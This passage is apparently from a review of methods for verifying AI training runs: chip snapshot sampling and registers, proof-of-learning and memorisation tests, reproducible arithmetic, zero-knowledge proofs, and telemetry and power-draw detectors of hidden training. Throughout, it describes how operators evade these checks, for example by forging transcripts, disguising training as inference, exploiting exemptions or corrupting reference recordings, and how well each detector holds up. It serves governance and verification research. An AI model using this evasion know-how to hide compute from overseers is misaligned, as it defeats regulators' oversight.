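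The formula also assumes that chips work at full speed, so it overestimates the number of inspections needed when they run slower. At 40 per cent utilisation, the operator in the first example would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough. Training with 8-bit numbers would remove much of this safety margin, because it roughly doubles a chip's peak speed.

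Shavit's formula gives the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from before the run reaches H is not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The formula therefore counts only later snapshots, and assumes that the chips log them over at least another H of computation. In the first example, the 90 per cent chance of detection applies to runs of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more. To have the same chance of catching any run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the verifier would have to lower H to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and make about 1,530 inspections. Shavit argues that missing a smaller violation may have limited consequences, since a model's error falls slowly as compute increases.

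Frequent snapshots can slow a training run, because the other chips may have to wait while one logs. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days, a run on 16,000 chips would be interrupted about every 54 seconds. If each interruption stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose nearly 2 per cent of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose nearly 12 per cent. Taking snapshots every 100 days instead would cut these losses by 90 per cent, but the verifier in the first example would then need about 2,830 inspections a year instead of 771.

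### Inspecting chips worldwide

Several operators could share a forbidden run, each contributing a few chips. Inspectors who audited only one of them would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes that an international body treat all the world's chips as a single stockpile and sample from it. Operators would then gain nothing by dividing the run, because each chip is equally likely to be sampled regardless of who owns it.

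Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The rate of 1,000 a year is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the people needed to check transcripts and maintain the register. The estimate also assumes that every chip is registered and logs snapshots.

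Ten million chips at that speed are equivalent to 30 million H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and at that rate it would pass 30 million during 2026. Shavit's allowance for growth was reasonable in 2023 but may already be too small.

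A verifier interested only in the largest runs would need far fewer inspections. If H is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and there are ten million chips as fast as an H100, two people working at Shavit's rate could do the 1,530 inspections needed each year. The 90 per cent chance of detection would then apply only to runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more.

### Keeping a register of chips

These calculations all require a nearly complete register of chips, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. Shavit thought such a register feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make efficient AI chips in 2023. Each company that handled a chip after it left the factory would be responsible for it until the next company took over, so the verifier would know whom to investigate if chips disappeared.

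Sastry and colleagues also proposed an international register. They thought it would be difficult to build a factory for untraceable "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. They left open how to attach a unique identifier to each chip cheaply and how tracking would affect owners' privacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding random audits of companies along the supply chain, from factories to data centres.

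The register and random sampling can be useful even without snapshots. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adopts Shavit's sampling as a way to find out whether an operator has secretly moved chips from a declared site. In the same year, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a similar check for American export controls, with its own formula:

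**Number of inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)**

S is the number of controlled chips abroad, and N is the number of smuggled chips the government wants to be sure of detecting. If 10,000 out of a million chips are missing, 229 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, most of it for staff.

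Owners would send the selected chips to a nearby US government office at short notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a shipping deadline of 24 to 48 hours, which would leave an owner little time to bring a chip back from another country. Removing a chip for inspection would add little work, because data centres already remove faulty ones regularly. In one study the paper cites, operators replaced 0.45 per cent of their Nvidia A100s and H100s a year.

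The US export-control agency still had no central register when Avellar and Grunewald wrote, three years after CNAS had proposed one. They also describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas to hide the illegal shipment of real servers to China. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only read the stickers could have counted them as real. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, having the chip attest to its identity.

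### Where the design could fail

By 2023 chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features that Shavit's design needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that logging weights on chips was one to five years away, though it considered the method worth trying on existing hardware. If the stock of chips keeps tripling every year, older chips will become a small share of the total, but there may still be enough of them for a forbidden run.

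Smuggled chips could be enough for a very large run. Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand may have reached China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). At 30 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s working together could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under six weeks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that violators might experiment on secret chips but still prefer monitored clusters for large-scale training, because those clusters have more computing power. This preference would help a verifier only if the secret clusters were fairly small.

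A more immediate problem is that operators also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Even a small exemption could defeat the system. If the verifier exempted 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in the first example, the operator would have 1,000 unmonitored chips, about three times what it needs for the run.

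Later researchers have looked for ways to do without exemptions. Kimpson's check of a chip's supply current, for example, can flag non-AI jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest recording how much computing time each declared job took. If the verifier knows how many chips the operator has, and the operator says they ran almost continuously, the declared jobs should account for nearly all the available time, and a hidden run would leave a gap in that total.

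Distributed training threatens Shavit's design less than it threatens rules based on the size of a data centre. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers tracking individual chips among the most effective ways to stop developers from evading such rules. Developers could also divide a run among several cloud companies, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers much easier now that training methods need less communication between sites. Shavit's inspectors would still have a good chance of catching such a run if all the companies' chips were in the register, but they would not catch one on gaming graphics cards, which the design leaves out. Shavit suggested that governments might respond by regulating the high-capacity network switches that runs on gaming cards could require.

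The verifier also has to trust the firmware. The chip must block any version that doesn't log snapshots, including older ones, and attest early on that the operator has installed the right version. Otherwise the operator could wait to install it until just before an inspection. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. For states that don't trust the chipmaker, Shavit suggests security components with public designs that each side can examine, and packaging that reveals tampering.

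Two papers from 2026 keep part of Shavit's approach but change what the verifier records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes that the verifier send calculations to a chip at random times, to be performed on data already in the chip's memory. The verifier checks both the answer and how long it took. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the verifier instead keeps hashes of the data entering and leaving a cluster. It later picks a hash, and the operator must reproduce the matching traffic. An operator that passes enough of these checks would have had no time left on its cluster for a hidden job. The verifier doesn't have to trust the firmware on the operator's chips, but the operator must keep detailed records and rerun some of its work.

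Shavit's design also depends on dangerous models continuing to need large runs. Better algorithms make those runs smaller, and a growing stock of chips makes a run of any fixed size harder to find. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability was halving every eight months. If that continued and the world's stock of chips tripled every year, the number of inspections needed to catch a model of fixed ability would grow more than eightfold each year. The number needed to catch the largest runs would stay roughly constant as long as those runs grew as fast as the stock. A verifier with a fixed number of inspectors could therefore keep monitoring the largest runs but would gradually lose the ability to catch smaller ones that produced equally dangerous models.

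## Proving that a training run happened as declared

If an inspector finds the hash of an unfamiliar model on a chip and the operator hands over a training transcript to explain it, the verifier has to decide whether the run described in the transcript produced the model. The verifier could check by repeating the whole run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The operator will also want to keep its weights and data secret.

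Without further rules, an operator could easily fake a transcript by claiming that the finished weights were its random starting point and that training barely changed them. Choi and colleagues therefore require that the checkpoints, which are the intermediate weights in the transcript, come from training on the declared data. They also require that the operator be unable to find a second, innocent dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

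### Rerunning selected steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save their weights at regular intervals and record which data they used at each step. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier and timestamps it, so that nobody else can claim it first. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. A developer that started from an existing model must supply an earlier proof for that model.
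2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. It reruns the intervals with the largest movements and compares the results with the saved weights, allowing a small tolerance.

The largest changes in the weights between checkpoints are the most suspicious, because honest training usually changes them gradually, while a forged record may contain jumps. If a pass through the data takes 10,000 steps and the verifier reruns five intervals of 100 steps, it repeats 5 per cent of the work. Storage can be a bigger burden. One checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand would take 810 terabytes.

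Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Srivastava and colleagues describe later work that showed forgers could do it with less, partly by exploiting the tolerance allowed for hardware differences.

Jia and colleagues also designed proof-of-learning against a different kind of opponent. They wanted to settle disputes over model ownership and to check work done by untrusted computers, so they assumed a forger would be trying to avoid the cost of training. An operator hiding a forbidden run might willingly spend more on a forgery than the run itself cost.

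### What a model remembers of its training data

Choi and colleagues try to stop this richer opponent by taking away its control over the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes every item in its dataset, hashes all those hashes together with a random number, and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing one character in the dataset changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the data order. The operator can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that data.

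The verifier still has to check that the model trained on the declared data in the declared order. For this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. They measure this for each piece of text:

**Memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text**

They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order, and was clearer in the version with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

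Choi and colleagues then simulated several ways to cheat:

- **Joining two runs.** The operator reports the start of one run and the end of another, hiding the data used at the start of the second. The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the segments that supposedly came before it.
- **Smoothing the jump.** The operator invents checkpoints between the two runs by averaging their weights. These invented checkpoints don't show the usual memorisation, and the verifier can see this from 1 per cent of the data.
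- **Leaving data out.** The verifier finds the level of new memorisation that the lowest tenth of unseen texts fall below. If the operator had skipped all the declared data, about a tenth of it would fall below that level too. If only 3 per cent does, the operator skipped at most about 30 per cent. In the tests, this estimate distinguished honest segments from ones with as little as 5 per cent missing.
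- **Adding secret data.** Memorisation tests can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Rerunning the affected segment did reveal it, even when the addition was only 5 per cent of one segment.

Secret additions of data matter most to a verifier measuring training compute, because training on extra data takes extra computation. A verifier that reruns only some segments may miss the altered ones. If an operator added data to nine of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run, four random reruns would have about a 96 per cent chance of including an altered one. If it added data to only one segment, the chance would be 22 per cent. A large addition to a single segment also makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows where to look. However, Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

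With 1 per cent of the data sampled, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting reruns. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, slightly less than IBM used to train its Granite 3.0 8B model.

The tests are heuristics, and Choi and colleagues expected other researchers to find new attacks. An operator might, for example, hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Memorisation also seemed weaker near the end of training. A more serious limitation for current models is that the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Developers of reasoning models could therefore use the method to verify only the main run.

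### Why the same code gives different results

A verifier that reruns part of an honest transcript will often get slightly different weights, because computers round the result of each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

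AI chips divide large sums among thousands of processing units. Different types of chip have different numbers of units and amounts of fast memory, so they add the numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the result. Developers can usually get identical results on one type of chip with the right software settings, but not across types. The differences grow over many updates, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions.

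Jia and colleagues tolerate small differences between the original run and the repeat, which also makes forgery somewhat easier. Srivastava and colleagues instead try to make the two results identical. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences except where a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in these close cases, and whoever repeats the run rounds the same way.

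### Repeating the run when someone objects

Srivastava and colleagues use this method in a scheme for customers who pay another company to train a model. The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the model unless the customer becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The company and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. If the final hashes match, so does every checkpoint. If they differ, the two sides keep halving the range of checkpoints until they find where they first disagreed, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training in that interval to see who is wrong.

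The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The size of the rounding records could become a serious problem for larger models. The GPT-2 test needed about 18 to 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the record for Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would exceed 500 petabytes, and a larger model would need more space per token because it calculates more numbers. The auditor used only 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, so the record could shrink greatly if researchers learned to predict which ones the auditor would need. Srivastava and colleagues left training across several chips, which every large run requires, for future work.

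*Verde* (2025) describes a similar scheme that doesn't need rounding records. Its software makes different types of chip do the arithmetic in the same order, and it covers all the operations needed to run Meta's Llama models. At least two computers must do the whole job, so the total amount of computing at least doubles, though it stays below ten times the original.

These schemes suit a customer who occasionally disputes a small training job. A regulator would need an auditor with a cluster comparable to the developer's, and would have to let that auditor see the data and weights. The matching arithmetic may be more useful combined with sampling, because a verifier that reruns only a few segments could then require an exact match.

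### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The operator first publishes a short fingerprint of its data and weights, similar in purpose to a hash. It then rewrites the training step as a very long list of equations in whole numbers. The verifier sends random challenges that combine these equations, and if even one value is false, the operator will almost certainly give a wrong answer. One common technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds of questions. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

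The verifier can usually check the proof in under a second, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for 8 or 16 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the software fits it on one chip only by processing one layer at a time.

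Early systems proved the training of very small models. In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand parameters. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkDL could prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds.

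Kaizen, a system from 2024, combines the proofs of successive training steps, so the final proof doesn't get longer as training continues. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for Kaizen and six seconds for their own method on the same task.

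Researchers have since extended proofs to much larger models by proving less of the training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a type of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs of the same type of training, but Xia and colleagues could not find a model size for them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor chooses some test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them, but does not prove any training steps.

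| Work | What the operator proves | Parameters | Time to produce proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Forward and backward passes | 10 million | Tens of seconds |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
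| Liang and colleagues | Test score of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Test score of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The times come from different hardware, so they aren't directly comparable. Liang and colleagues also calculated theirs by adding up separate measurements of each operation, without producing a complete proof.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop zkLoRA, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to Llama 3.1 405B, proving the run would take Meta's 16,000 chips about 220 years. A verifier could ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps, but proving even one step in a thousand would take about as long as the run itself.

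A LoRA proof also doesn't cover how the developer trained the original model, even though that training usually uses most of the computation. Similarly, a test score could help a regulator check a claim about a model's abilities, but a small run and an enormous one could produce the same score.

These systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, but developers normally train with floating-point numbers, so an operator that wanted to prove its actual run would probably have to change how it trains.

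Hiding the data also makes it harder to check rules about what a model was trained on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit that partly solves this. The developer proves that its hidden dataset produced the hidden weights, and an auditor can then ask the developer to calculate and prove specific facts about the data or the weights. According to Liang and colleagues, ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

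### Cost, secrecy and scale

| Approach | Extra computation | What the operator reveals | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3 per cent, plus any reruns | Data, weights and code | 1 billion parameters (124 million for simulated cheating) |
| Full repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20 to 40 per cent more time for the developer, plus a full run by the auditor | Data, weights and code | 117 million parameters |
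| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the original work for LoRA | Fingerprints and the fact proved | 13 billion for LoRA, about 10 million for full training |

Only sampled checks require little enough computation for the largest runs, but they offer the weakest guarantee and are far from proven at that scale. By the 6ND formula, the GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments used about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, around 1.5 million times less than the European threshold.

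Secrecy may be an easier problem than cost. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could give the verifier only hashes, and supply the matching data and weights on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust. Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data hidden from its owner, might serve a similar purpose. A domestic regulator might need neither, since it can require companies to open their records.

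### Rerunning a model's answers

An operator could also disguise training as inference, so a verifier may want to rerun some of the answers a model supposedly gave to customers. This takes much less computation than rerunning training, because each answer is a separate small job and the verifier can choose a few at random. The proposal to record a cluster's traffic and later make the operator reproduce parts of it also depends on being able to rerun answers.

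Rounding also complicates checks on inference. A busy server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers and so how it rounds them. The same question can get a slightly different answer at a busier time. *DiFR* (2025) explains that software can prevent this by using the same order for every batch size. A verifier with the same model, software and type of chip can then rerun a request once and look for an exact match. This is harder with real services, which often use several types of chip and their own custom software.

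Developers of inference software have also worked on this problem, because their customers want repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, replays it in batches of a fixed size, and corrects the text if the two versions differ. *Vosti* (2026) tests a wider range of causes of differing output, such as whether the server reuses work from an earlier request that began with the same words. It finds mismatches in widely used inference software, and reports that its own repeatable version runs at a comparable speed when most of the work is generating text.

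*EigenAI* (2026) uses exact repetition to settle disputes about whether a provider ran the model it promised. Several computers rerun the request, and even a one-bit difference counts as evidence of cheating or error. As with checking a training run, whoever does the rerun needs access to the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, but they are improving faster for inference than for training. In 2024, it took just under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues also list a newer claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but it comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

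## Telling training from other work by telemetry and power draw

Rerunning part of a job can show whether a declared run took place, but the operator has to keep detailed records and let a verifier use them. Without those records, a verifier may still be able to tell training from inference, because the two use a chip differently and this affects how much power it draws. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether the difference is clear enough to catch training that an operator has passed off as other work.

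### Why training leaves a trace

Inference involves only forward passes, while training also involves backward passes and weight updates. An update takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read every weight from memory and write back a new value. Memory can't supply numbers as fast as the chip can process them, so the arithmetic units are idle for much of the update and the chip draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update is the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

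### What a cloud provider can already see

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to notice training. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that these companies could probably recognise a large training run from the billing records and basic technical data they already have on how customers use the hardware. They would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the model trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

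The largest developers often own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so the cloud provider may not be an independent observer. *Governing Through the Cloud* also left open how well a provider could recognise training that a customer had disguised.

A customer might instead split a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2025) designed a way to detect this from what cloud companies could realistically observe. They analysed a range of ways to split a run and concluded that their method would catch them. But in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that this depends on each company recognising training on its own chips. The companies, or a regulator, would also have to combine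 their records. Rahman doubts that split runs could be found from internet traffic, because most traffic is encrypted and these runs may not need much of it.

### Using the chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips report telemetry, meaning readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting it doesn't expose the customer's data or noticeably slow their work. Rahman, of MIRI, and Sabiha Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours and included training, inference, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised about half of the training runs.

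They used these recordings to train a random forest, a classifier made up of hundreds of decision trees that each vote on the answer. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment in a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

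When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99 per cent accurate. It did much worse when trained on only one consumer graphics card, often scoring below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When they tested it on each disguise after training it only on the others, its accuracy averaged 95 per cent, excluding the final round. In that round, the evader could study the previous classifier, and detection rates for the new disguises ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. A regulator using this method would therefore need to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

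Rahman and Tajdari expect the regulator to have the advantage, partly because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference. Disguising the training can't avoid this extra energy use. But the difference helps only if the regulator knows how many tokens the chip processed, because training on one token takes about as much energy as inference on three.

All these results assume the readings are genuine. A cloud company can collect the readings itself, since its customers don't control the underlying machine, but an outside regulator would need tamper-resistant sensors or its own measurements.

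### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe to record 930 five-second traces from one H200. The traces covered 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. A classifier that always answered "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

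The probe took about 10 million samples a second, far more than the classifier needed. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second, so a regulator could probably use simpler equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the models they timed. An operator that lost 69 per cent would need more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, although it had not been trained on them. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current during a weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a new one.

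Kimpson later tested two versions of their classifier on his own recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguised examples detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classified every recording of a model processing customers' prompts as training. The version trained without disguised examples made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it completely missed one of the three shared runs. A verifier couldn't have predicted either failure from the data used to train the classifiers.

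### Checking for anything that wasn't declared

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training, because a program flags anything that differs from recordings of the declared work. In his experiment, the declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The program scored five-second stretches of current, starting one second apart, by how unusual they were compared with the recordings. Kimpson used a second set of recordings to choose the threshold for flagging a stretch. An alarm began when the program flagged three out of five consecutive stretches.

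He made 23.4 hours of recordings and set aside one day of them as a test. That day included 188 scored episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among inference. The program detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining 28.5 minutes of inference produced no false alarms, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own probe, would have more than 1,100 an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate individually.

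For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work from the same chip. Both methods caught all 188 episodes, but they behaved differently on other work:

| | Classifier | Check against permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must record | Training and other work | Every permitted workload |
| What an alarm means | The chip is probably training | The chip is doing something undeclared |
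| False alarms in 28.5 minutes of inference | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms in 8.35 idle hours | 0 | 1 |
| Response to undeclared non-AI work | No alarm | In alarm 99.8 per cent of the time |

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on data from the chip it would monitor. Another version, trained on separate recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, detected only 0.6 per cent of the hardest hidden run. A verifier using a classifier trained elsewhere would therefore have to test it on the operator's normal work first.

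The check against permitted work is better suited to an agreement under which an operator must declare everything it runs. It should also be harder to fool, because hidden training has to resemble a declared job rather than just look unlike training. But a cloud company with thousands of customers might struggle to record every kind of job, and Kimpson didn't test how much more recording would be needed as the number of permitted jobs grew. He found that recordings from a single session weren't enough. A reference made in about four minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days.

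An alarm also doesn't prove that the operator broke a rule. For example, the program flagged a run that discarded all its weight updates and so couldn't improve a model. Nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, and Kimpson suggests treating these alarms the same way.

His results probably overstate somewhat how well his detector would catch a determined operator. He tested no disguises that adapted to the detector, and he left out the one that Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari, had found hardest to catch. The margin was also thin: permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

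### When the reference recordings are wrong

Kimpson's method uses one set of reference recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. He tested what happens if either set is incomplete or includes recordings of training.

If a permitted job is missing from both sets, the method raises so many false alarms that the verifier would soon realise something was wrong. With recordings of text generation only, the program was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

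If a permitted job is missing only from the first set, the program fails silently. It hasn't learned that the job is permitted, so it gives the job a high score in the second set, which raises the threshold for everything else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but included it in the second, the program missed all 188 episodes and gave no alarms on permitted work. A verifier could easily conclude, wrongly, that the operator was behaving well.

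Including training in either set also makes the program miss runs it should detect, with no sign of error. The program missed the hardest hidden run entirely when training made up about 5 per cent of the second set, and it missed ordinary fine-tuning when training made up 7 per cent of the first. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them.

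The verifier can also run known training and check whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, but not the monitor whose second set was 5 per cent training, which still flagged more than 99 per cent. So the test has to use training that is as hard to recognise as any the operator might be hiding.

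### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, compared with up to 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Small experiments like his can show that training leaves a trace on one chip, but they omit much of what happens in a large run.

In some ways large runs should be easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tested training on up to eight chips and caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised cases. The chips in a large run draw less power while they exchange results, usually about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in time with the training. This rhythm is barely visible on a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured a variation of about 0.4 per cent on one A100. In their model of a large cluster, based on published measurements, power drops by about 30 per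 cent.

A verifier could therefore use one meter for a whole building instead of a probe on every chip. The meter would also pick up all the other work in the building, and the rhythm itself drifts as chips slow down or overheat. Kimpson and colleagues deal with the drift by using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measure the strength of each frequency in every frame. A program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

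**Score = (total strength along the path − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames**

The strength of a frequency is the logarithm of its power divided by the median for that frame. The penalty is 1 for each step of 0.0625 cycles per second between frames. The path can follow a slowly drifting rhythm with little penalty, so training scores high. Inference scores low because its variations are spread over many frequencies.

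Measurements from whole data centres are mostly private, so Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In the simulation, one main job accounted for 90 per cent of the peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The program caught at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods in which the main job was undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted substantially. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program caught only a third of the periods.

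Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The program still caught at least 95 per cent of periods at 43 of those settings. The most effective strategy they found, a variant they tested separately, hid 73 per cent of five-minute periods. By combining results over a day, the verifier could still catch 87 per cent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Watching for longer wouldn't have helped with most of the runs it missed.

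This strategy made training less efficient, though it didn't slow the chips down. In a test, training a model with 30 million parameters to the same result took 93 per cent more compute. With the same penalty, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Nobody has tested whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

The simulation is a reasonable first test, but its inference data is a weak point because Kimpson and colleagues designed that part of the model themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. If inference in a real data centre is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be much higher. Large batches of inference jobs can produce a rhythm like that of training, and so can the circuits that manage a chip's power.

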